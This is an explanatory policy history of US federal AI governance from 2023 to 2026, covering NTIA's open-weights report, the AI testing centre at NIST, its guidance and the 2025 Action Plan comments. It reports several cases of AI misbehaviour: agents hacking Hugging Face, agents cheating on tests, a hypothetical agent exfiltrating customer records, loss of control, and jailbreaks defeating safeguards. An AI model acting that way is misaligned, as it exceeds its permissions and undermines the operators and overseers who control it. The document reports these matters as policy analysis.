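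Thorn, a child protection group, wrote that people were already using open models to turn ordinary photographs of children into sexual images, which they then used for extortion and bullying.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights argued that researchers need them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its models, pointed to a study of how language models memorise their training data. The researchers, some of whom worked at Google, had said they could not have done the work without EleutherAI's models and data. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, listed research that closed models don't permit, on security and on how models work internally.

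Open weights also save a start-up the cost of training a model. Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA that this let small developers compete with the companies that controlled the best closed models, and Engine, which represents start-ups, made a similar point. NTIA accepted the argument for products built on AI models, but doubted that open weights would bring much competition in building the most advanced models, because training them costs so much.

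Several respondents thought openness would make AI more secure. IBM said that outsiders can do only very limited testing without a model's weights. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency expected responsibly developed open models to be less vulnerable, on the whole, than models the public can't audit. The agency's argument mainly concerns accidental flaws, such as a weakness in software that a hospital has installed. Public scrutiny helps the hospital fix the flaw, but does little to stop someone who has downloaded a model to attack the hospital.

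Many of these arguments suited the interests of the respondents making them. OpenAI sold access to closed models. Meta gave its models away. Databricks, which sold services for building on open models, told NTIA that developers should be free to release weights "even at the frontier level". But some respondents argued against their apparent interest or saw merit on both sides. Google published open models but warned that such models could speed up the spread of faked images and disinformation. RAND said that releasing weights helps outsiders find flaws and biases, but suggested that developers could provide many of the same benefits by giving people controlled access to a model without releasing its weights.

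### How long does the government have?

If a dangerous ability always appears in closed models first, the government can study it there and act before an open model has it. NTIA called the time between the two the "policymaking runway", and its notice had asked people to estimate how long it is.

| Respondent | Time for an open model to match a closed one |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 18 months |
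| Unlearn.AI, a health technology company | Six months to a year |
| Stability AI, a developer of open models | About 28 months for GPT-2, but only about eight for GPT-3.5 |
| Meta | No general estimate possible |

Stability AI thought the interval between closed models and comparable open ones was shrinking. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen it. If the interval is eight months and Congress takes two years to pass a restriction, a warning from a closed model comes far too late for Congress to act on. An agency that already had the legal power might act in time.

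### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Suppose that making a certain virus takes 20 steps. An untrained person might manage 10 of them with a search engine, 12 with a closed model that refuses some questions, and 13 with an open model with its safeguards removed. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is the one step that the closed model doesn't already make possible. Counting all 13 steps would greatly overstate the effect of publication.

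The idea reached NTIA from outside research. In December 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published a policy brief urging governments to ask how much risk open models add to that of closed models and existing technologies such as search engines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and others, set out how to assess this added risk for a particular threat. Bommasani's group also sent NTIA a comment that used the same definition. NTIA wrote that commenters generally agreed with the approach, and one endnote quotes 17 of them on it, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and Johns Hopkins.

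NTIA's definition makes the same two comparisons, with closed models and with other technologies, and elsewhere the report quotes Kapoor and colleagues directly. This is good evidence that their research influenced the report, but weaker evidence that the comments did, because NTIA's staff had clearly read the paper, which the endnotes cite about 15 times. In its February notice, NTIA had also already asked people to compare open models with closed ones and with other software and sources of information.

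NTIA added its own condition that, when considering a restriction, the government should count only the risk a future model would add to that of open models already in circulation, since nobody can recall those. This is sensible for a single decision but could go badly wrong over many, because each release might be only slightly more dangerous than the last. No single release would then look worth stopping, even if the tenth was far more dangerous than the first. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another, but its condition could still allow a series of small increases in risk. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools of 2023, would show the total increase.

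A marginal risk test also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction, since they must show that open weights add to existing risks. That is difficult for models that don't exist yet, which may explain part of the test's appeal to companies that release weights. NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models after their release, so proof of a danger might come too late to withhold the weights. Johns Hopkins, which accepted the test, noted that the few small studies of biological risk hadn't examined models deliberately trained on virology research.

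### What NTIA decided

NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks of open weights came to substantially outweigh the benefits. Possible actions included banning the release of some weights and controlling laboratory materials. NTIA also said the government needed more expert staff because it couldn't yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

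NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of some closed models, and to require them where the law allowed, because closed models were the best guide to what open ones would soon be able to do. This would have put new duties on companies that didn't release any model weights.

An appendix shows how the thresholds might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can buy the materials. If making the weapon takes a doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could make it with materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA offered this as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists.

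The report found a clear increase in marginal risk in one area, sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. But most of the models involved were outside the report's scope. The order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model people used to make such material, has 860 million. Size was becoming a poor guide to ability in language models too. NTIA noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although only Llama 2 was large enough for the order to cover.

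NTIA was less worried about weapons, writing that no model then available gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. This is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's testimony a year earlier that AI tools could already fill in some of the missing steps. NTIA put loss of control in an endnote, calling it speculative because AI agents couldn't yet carry out complex tasks on their own. That reasoning no longer held by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

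The agency's publicity favoured open models more strongly than the report did. In a press release, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness", though a fact sheet from NTIA (2024) limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems". Two groups that had submitted comments responded the same day. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, highlighted the lack of evidence for restrictions. The Open Technology Institute welcomed the report's broad approach in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

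### Did the comments change the outcome?

NTIA said it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its two events. About 75 of the report's 286 endnotes cite responses to the request, from about 50 of the 332 respondents. About a dozen notes cite the Center for Democracy & Technology. Most of the other endnotes cite research papers, news articles and government documents. The comments were therefore an important source, but NTIA could have found many of the same arguments elsewhere.

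The February notice suggests that NTIA was already leaning towards its eventual recommendation. It had three paragraphs on what open models might offer and one on their dangers. When NTIA announced the request, its head, Alan Davidson, said the comments would help it "chart a policy path to promote both safety and innovation". The eventual recommendation, to monitor the risks without restricting the models, closely fits that aim. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also written favourably about open weights three weeks before the report came out.

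People on both sides could also accept NTIA's recommendation. GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, had said the evidence didn't justify restrictions. Johns Hopkins was much more worried, but it only wanted the government to prepare export controls in case they became necessary, which is very close to NTIA's plan to keep restrictions available. Johns Hopkins may have persuaded the agency, but an agency with little evidence and no regulatory power would probably have reached the same compromise on its own.

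The comments are more likely to have affected the report's treatment of free speech, because none of the questions in the notice mentioned the First Amendment. The Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla and the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, all argued that the amendment might protect the publication of weights, much as some courts have protected the publication of computer code. NTIA listed this among the drawbacks of restricting weights and said that any restriction would need constitutional analysis. Its lawyers might have thought of the problem without the comments.

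On the main question, the comments mostly gave NTIA reasons for a conclusion it was already likely to reach. Evidence that would change this judgement, such as an early draft that favoured restrictions, is not public.

### The larger consultation on accountability

In April 2023, NTIA requested comment on how audits and other checks could show whether AI systems were trustworthy, and gave people two months to reply. It received more than 1,400 comments, over four times as many as the 2024 request drew, and published its report in March 2024.

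The accountability report recommended much more government action. NTIA's summary in the July report said the agency had found strong arguments for compulsory audits of AI systems that pose a high risk to people's rights or safety. NTIA wanted the government to write guidelines for auditors and, where needed, require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models. It thought companies' assessments of their own systems were not enough.

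The recommendation for general audit requirements had more comments behind it than the one on open weights, but it had less effect because it needed new legislation, which Congress did not pass. The open-weights recommendation was to refrain from acting, which required no vote, budget or new rule. Judging the open-weights request only by whether policy matched the recommendation would therefore greatly overstate its influence.

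The 2023 consultation contributed to the 2024 one. In July 2024, NTIA cited its accountability report when it recommended audits of closed models, so people who commented in 2023 may have influenced the advice on a subject that the first request wasn't about.

### Open weights after 2024

The Biden administration followed the advice not to restrict open models. When it limited exports of the weights of the most powerful models in January 2025, it exempted weights that developers had published. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI later that month. This made little difference to open models because NTIA's report had created no rule to repeal.

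On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. In 2024, much of the security argument had been about whether China would copy American models. NTIA had also argued that open American models could attract users abroad who might otherwise adopt a rival's, and R1 made this argument much more pressing. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models and told NTIA to help smaller businesses use them.

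In 2026 no general federal rule stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. The timing of the classified tests under Trump's June order matters more for open models, because officials have to find a dangerous ability before the developer publishes the weights, whereas a company can still withdraw a closed model after release.

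## The government's own AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

NTIA tested no open models itself and relied on information from others. The Commerce Department was already building an office that could run tests, the AI Safety Institute. Vice President Harris announced it while in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order. Commerce placed it inside NIST. The institute hired outside researchers, tested models that companies volunteered, and asked the public to comment on its guidance. Commerce has since renamed it twice, and by November 2026 its staff were informally answering to the White House.

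The centre has never had the power to make a company submit a model or to stop a release. Bills in Congress would give its work a firmer legal basis.

### Hiring from the AI safety community

In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. Kelly was a White House economic adviser who had worked on Biden's order. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's earlier work on managing AI risks, became chief technology officer.

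Paul Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety was much more contentious. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI and helped develop the now standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. He had also estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die.

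In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign if he got the job because they feared his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Raimondo announced his appointment in April anyway. He gave up his seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, where RAND's Jason Matheny had also served.

In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties raised a similar worry about the whole field when they wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that findings were often "self-referential" and had not received enough criticism from other specialists.

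There is little sign that Christiano's appointment changed the institute's agenda. Its first published tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test for weapons, hacking and self-copying. His views about catastrophe could have affected which problems the institute chose, since a small office can't test for everything, but they could not change whether a model solved a particular hacking problem, because another laboratory could repeat the test. NIST also had few people to choose from, because hardly anyone had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities by early 2024, and most who had done so worked for AI companies or for nonprofits like Christiano's.

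### The consortium and the first agreements

Commerce also created a consortium for experts who would stay in their own jobs. It began in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities, nonprofits and state governments. Members signed research agreements with NIST and joined working groups on subjects such as measuring what models can do and attacking them to find weaknesses. They could offer methods and data, but NIST decided what to publish.

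On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The institute did not announce any right to delay a release. The companies got free testing by people with government expertise.

In September 2025, OpenAI said that the centre's staff had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known trick could have taken over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

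### What a model test involves

To test a model for dangerous abilities, the staff usually put it in a closed computing environment with tools, such as a program for running code. They give it tasks whose results they can check, then compare its score with those of other models and sometimes human experts. They may also try to get past the model's safeguards, or have the company supply a version without them.

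The institute and its British counterpart published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. The American team gave the model public hacking challenges that required it to find and exploit flaws in insecure code. It solved 32.5 percent of them, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 percent in a test published a month later. The American team also tested Claude with publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked.

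These hacking scores counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually try again.

A pass-or-fail test also doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. A model that can crash a program but not take control of it would fail, yet it may be only one step away from a working attack. In a 2026 test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, NIST divided the process of building an attack into milestones and counted the tasks on which the model reached each one. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and beat GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June.

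Testers will underestimate a model if they give it poor tools or instructions. They can also overestimate it if it cheats, for example by finding a published solution online. NIST's research blog has a post on cheating by AI agents.

The reports on Chinese models also help answer NTIA's 2024 question of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. That four-month gap is shorter than any estimate NTIA reported for recent models in 2024. The centre published the assessment about three weeks after the model's release, when anyone could already download the model.

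### Two drafts of the misuse guidance

The institute's main guidance document, NIST AI 800-1, advises developers on how to stop people from misusing powerful models. The first draft came out in July 2024, with comments due by 9 September. Its seven objectives ranged from predicting a planned model's dangerous abilities to publishing information about misuse after release. Developers were to decide before training how much risk they would accept, protect the model from theft, and release it only once the safeguards were good enough.

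More than 70 experts responded. NIST issued a second draft on 15 January 2025 and said which changes it had made after reading the comments. One comment came from Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, whose work on marginal risk NTIA had also used. Several of their requests match changes in the second draft.

| What the Stanford group requested | What the second draft did |
|---|---|
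| Stronger guidance on evaluations that other researchers can reproduce | Added detail on how to evaluate models, with an appendix on methods |
| Guidance for other organisations in the supply chain | Added advice for organisations besides the original developer |
| Continued release of open models unless evidence shows marginal risk | Gave marginal risk more emphasis and explained how open developers could use the guidance |
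| Guidance on risks other than misuse | Remained a document about misuse |

The second draft also added appendices that applied the advice to cyber attacks and to chemical and biological weapons. It still did not treat loss of control as a separate risk.

NIST changed the text and linked the changes to the comments, which is stronger evidence of influence than a citation in a footnote. It is harder to credit Stanford, because other commenters could have asked for the same things, and NTIA, in the same department, had adopted the marginal risk test by the end of July 2024, before the comment period closed.

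NIST has a practical reason to listen to people who comment on its draft guidance, because it can't make anyone follow the final version. If developers say they can't use a recommendation, NIST will achieve nothing by keeping it. This gives the most influence to the companies whose cooperation NIST needs most.

The changes had limited practical effect because the second draft appeared five days before Trump took office. A year later, NIST still cited that draft in its request for information on AI agents.

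The centre has continued to publish drafts for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for views by 31 March 2026 on how to run standard tests of language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave the researchers' findings on how reliable agents are, which an average score can conceal. Two agents may both complete 70 percent of their tasks, but one might fail at the same tasks every time while the other fails unpredictably, and a business could plan around only the first. In November the centre added the draft on measuring uplift, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

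### The 2026 request on AI agents

The January 2026 request for information concerned agents, AI systems that can act on their own, for example by sending emails or changing files. NIST asked about three dangers: an attacker might feed an agent harmful instructions or training data, someone might build a hidden weakness into the model, or an agent might do damage without any attacker because it pursues the wrong goal. With the third danger, a request about security also covered loss of control, seven months after the government had removed "safety" from the centre's name.

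NIST asked how the threats to agents differ from those to ordinary software, which controls work, and how to detect an incident once an agent is in use. It also asked how to limit what an agent can access, and whether anyone can reverse its unwanted actions. Its final questions were about where the government's help was most urgent and what other countries were doing. NIST did not want comments on people using agents for cyber attacks, unless the comments bore directly on the agents' own security.

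Two think tanks that generally favour markets and innovation submitted very different answers to the same docket, one before the 9 March deadline and the other in an undated letter.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposed two technical standards. The first would govern who can use a model's most powerful hacking abilities. AI companies currently run their own programmes for trusted users, with unclear criteria, and don't recognise each other's approvals. Under a common standard, a hospital's security team could prove its identity and expertise once, then use several companies' models to look for flaws in its own systems.

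The foundation's second proposal was to monitor agents while they work. Suppose a company lets an agent read customer records to prepare a sales report, and the agent begins copying them to an outside server. The agent may have valid permission for each step, so a check on permissions alone could miss the problem. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with its assigned task might catch it. The foundation also suggested a "risk budget" to limit the total harm an agent could do over a long job, and a standard form for reporting incidents and near misses.

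The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information* focused on legal obstacles. AI companies may hesitate to share information about attacks because cooperating with competitors can expose them to antitrust suits. The institute wanted NIST to encourage the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to create a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue companies for certain kinds of cooperation on safety and security. It also wanted the two agencies to update a 2014 policy on sharing cyber threat information to cover attacks specific to AI, such as instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads. It supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

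NIST could work on the foundation's proposals directly, whereas most of what the Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted depended on other agencies. But the safe harbour addresses a problem with the foundation's plan, because a common form for reporting incidents is of little use if companies' lawyers tell them not to share their reports. A badly drafted safe harbour could also let large developers agree on standards that keep smaller ones out.

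In October 2026 the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on agents that get out of control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. It advises them to monitor for unexpected activity, keep evidence, be able to shut an agent down, check that it is contained before restarting it, notify the government, and share information with the public. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.

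The foundation's ideas on monitoring and incident reporting overlap with this guidance, but two events probably mattered more. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents that NIST held in response to Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) identified, among other needs, a need to help model developers prepare for incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The January request was mostly about agents already in use, while the October guidance was about training and testing, so the comments are unlikely to have set its subject, though they may have affected the details.

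### New names and changing leaders

| Name | From | Main change in its stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Test advanced models and develop safety guidance |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Serve as industry's main contact in government, with a focus on national security and competition |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | Largely the same tasks, with "super intelligence" replacing "AI" |

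Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and prioritized reducing "ideological bias".

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute's new name would keep the word "safety", and that an early draft of the press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Within days the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

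The centre's work changed less than this language suggested. The task list reproduced by SSTI, a group that follows science and technology policy, still included voluntary standards and agreements with AI developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the result. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, it said the institute's "core mission" would continue because lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public supported it. The group had reason to present the change as a success, but the centre's later agreements and tests support its claim that the mission would continue.

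Some of the centre's priorities changed. NIST says its mission is now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also has to assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. NIST's examples of demonstrable risks don't include loss of control, and in 2025 officials might have said nobody had demonstrated it. That would have been much harder to argue after the hacking of Hugging Face, and the October guidance treats loss of control as a practical problem.

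NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name. The National (2026) reported that the agency had renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium and given it six task groups to reflect new goals, including AI innovation and adoption.

The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

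During Fall's time there, the centre made its largest group of testing agreements. On 5 May it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would let it test their models before release. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, staff removed the announcement from NIST's website days later, on an order that gave no reason. The removal left companies and the public unsure whether the White House supported the work, though it didn't cancel the agreements.

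The article describes a dispute over who should do the testing. Some national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to test models before release, because Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Under Trump's June order, the National Security Agency took charge of the classified tests, while the centre kept the unclassified ones.

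On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Within weeks, the centre was renamed again to match the president's preferred term.

### Reports that stopped

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November the Associated Press went further, writing that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

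The centre still publishes, but the public has mostly lost detailed reporting on the leading American models. The centre published its GLM-5.2 assessment in July. Its report on GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). NIST's publication list also includes the October guidance and the November draft on uplift.

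One argument for keeping some results private is that a detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help attackers. But the centre could withhold the methods and still publish a summary, as it did for Claude and o1 in 2024. The present arrangement also gives the public government test results where it needs them least, because any competent laboratory can download and test GLM-5.3, while few outsiders can test an unreleased American model. If the centre finds that an unreleased model is dangerous and tells only the company and other officials, the public has to trust them to act.

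### Closer to the White House

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (8 November 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' testing proposal would cost three to seven times the centre's annual budget in its first year.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This broadly fits an earlier account by the news site The Information, which Reuters summarised in October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). According to that account, three senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber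 Director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, the White House had a part in running the centre well before the Associated Press story, and with Lutnick's agreement.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or soften its findings to please AI companies. Officials could do this without altering a test score, by choosing not to test a favoured company's model, delaying a report until after the model's release, or keeping the result secret. The secrecy since June makes such interference harder to detect.

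However, the centre was never fully independent. It belongs to a department run by a cabinet member, and the dismissal of a director within days shows how little protection its leaders had before the October move. NIST's reputation for neutral measurement gave the centre some informal protection, but staff who answer to the president's advisers may find it harder to rely on that reputation.

Others see an advantage in the change. A small office inside NIST can't easily make the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies share information, and in May it could not keep its own announcement online. Kratsios and Cairncross have far more authority to settle disputes between agencies. With their support, the centre might be able to warn the president before a dangerous model is released, and it might get more money.

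Better access would help only if the president's advisers want to hear bad news. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would check their compliance. The centre is an obvious candidate to do the checking. The hopeful reading would be stronger if the centre were given that work and enough staff to do it, and the critics' case would be stronger if it stayed silent about American models. Congress, which controls the centre's budget, began asking in August why the reports had stopped. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has urged policymakers to increase that budget.

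## The 2025 AI Action Plan and its 10,068 public comments

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into a national plan for AI. It published 10,068 comments, more than 9,000 of them from individuals, most of whom wrote about copyright. The plan, released in July, did not address copyright but called for the government to test frontier models for threats to national security. The president's existing aims and the views of the people who drafted the plan probably shaped it more than the comments did.

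### A change of language

The White House changed its language on AI in January 2025, before Commerce took "safety" out of the name of its testing centre in June. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a new one, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safe" occurs in it only once, in the title of the order he had revoked. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan.

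On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, in 2023, had "AI safety" in its title. Vance began by saying he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He added that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. But Hodges (2025), in an approving opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quoted him as saying that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

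Some groups that wanted strong safety measures chose their words to suit the new administration. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, suggested renaming the AI Safety Institute the "AI Security Institute". Anthropic asked for tests of national security risks, but Dario Amodei had already asked the Senate for much the same in 2023.

### The request for comment

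The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025) came out on 6 February, five days before Vance's speech, and invited views on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It listed about twenty topics, from chips and energy to "risks, regulation and governance". It also said that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate", so anyone who wanted to bring back the order's reporting duty knew that the officials reading the comment had already rejected the idea.

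Each person or organisation could send one response of up to 15 pages. Respondents had to include a statement letting the government reuse their words "without attribution". Officials could therefore copy a sentence from a comment without the kind of citation NTIA had put in its 2024 endnotes.

Like other requests for information, this one didn't require OSTP to reply to commenters. In the notice, officials promised only to take comments "into consideration". Lynne Parker, OSTP's principal deputy director, went further in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), saying she looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas".

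The comment period closed on 15 March, and OSTP published the comments on 24 April. The White House said the comments had arrived over seven weeks, although the notice had allowed just over five. The plan followed on 23 July.

### Three studies of the comments

Two groups of researchers used language models to read the 10,068 comments. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and innovation policy think tank, used AI to extract specific recommendations and put them in a public database. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 comments came from individuals, about 40 percent of whom were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. Around 95 percent of the individual comments concerned AI and copyright, and many were about the effects on artists.

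IFP then focused on 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, including power stations, data centres, chip factories and building permits. Only 194 concerned export controls, and 156 concerned open-source AI. A recommendation could count under several topics, so the figures overlap.

*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), combines a close reading of 45 responses, mostly from companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, with a classification of the whole collection by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model labeled each comment with a type of sender and up to two of six outlooks. An "accelerationist", for example, wants speed and less regulation, while a "safety advocate" prioritizes long-term and catastrophic risks.

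In a trial, labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo matched Gemini's about 99 percent of the time for the type of sender and about 85 percent for the outlook. The labels were therefore fairly consistent, but they could still be wrong, since both models might mislabel the same sarcastic letter. After discarding 485 comments as vague or off-topic, the researchers had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last group is broader than its name suggests, since it includes the individuals, the universities and even JPMorgan Chase.

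The close reading shows more clearly what organisations wanted. Companies generally wanted light regulation and one national set of rules, but OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while IBM and Microsoft argued that customers would not adopt AI they didn't trust. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted regular audits for bias to be required by law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the public to have a say before agencies bought AI tools.

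For the third study, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took the 755 comments from organisations and compared them with the finished plan.

| Subject | In the comments | In the July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training and education in AI | Very common | Included |
| Data centres and energy | Very common | Included, with weaker environmental rules to speed up permits |
| NIST's framework for managing AI risks | Wide support | Kept, but without its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
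| Copyright | Nearly all individuals and many organisations | Nothing |
| A national privacy law | Common | Nothing |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Common | No new requirements |
| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few organisations | A top priority |

IAPP doesn't report how many comments raised each subject, so "common" reflects its reading of them. But the contrast at the bottom of the table is large enough to be clear without exact counts. On the day it released the plan, the White House also issued an executive order against "woke AI" in government.

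### How often catastrophe came up

None of the three studies counted the comments that mentioned catastrophic risk. IFP's nearest category is "evidence of risks", with 605 recommendations, or about one in eight. These include proposals to test frontier models, report security breaches and research how models work. The category covers AI risks of every kind, so the number about catastrophe is probably much smaller. IFP also found that frontier developers, as a group, tended to avoid the subject.

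Carvão and colleagues describe the safety advocates as a smaller but "tightly knit coalition", with Anthropic as its most vocal member. Their other main example is Intel, which wanted security features built into chips and better protection for private data. Those requests have little to do with models escaping control or helping someone make a weapon, so the coalition may have been even smaller than they describe.

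The classification could also miss commenters worried about catastrophe. The researchers told Gemini to label a comment "national security hawk" if it stressed international competition or the national interest, and in March 2025 a group worried about biological weapons had good reason to write in those terms. A comment with one paragraph warning of catastrophe and ten pages on energy could also get two other labels. Safety was clearly a minority concern in the docket, but nobody has measured what share of the comments raised it.

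Copyright dominated the comments from individuals. If 95 percent of individuals wrote about it, fewer than 500 wrote only about other subjects, though some of the copyright letters may also have mentioned other dangers.

### What thousands of similar letters can tell an agency

Comments are a poor guide to how many Americans hold an opinion, because commenters choose themselves. If one in 100 members of a profession of a million people wrote to an agency, and one in 100,000 of the other 330 million Americans did, the profession would send 10,000 comments and everyone else about 3,300. Three-quarters of the comments would then come from 0.3 percent of the population. The agency would learn more about public opinion from a random survey of 2,000 people.

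The total of 10,068 excludes submissions that NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, removed as "duplicative or non-responsive" before publishing the rest. Its page doesn't give the number removed. If a thousand members of a campaign had sent the same letter, the public file might show it once, or a thousand times if each member had changed a few words. Either way, an official would learn one argument and something about how well the campaign was organised.

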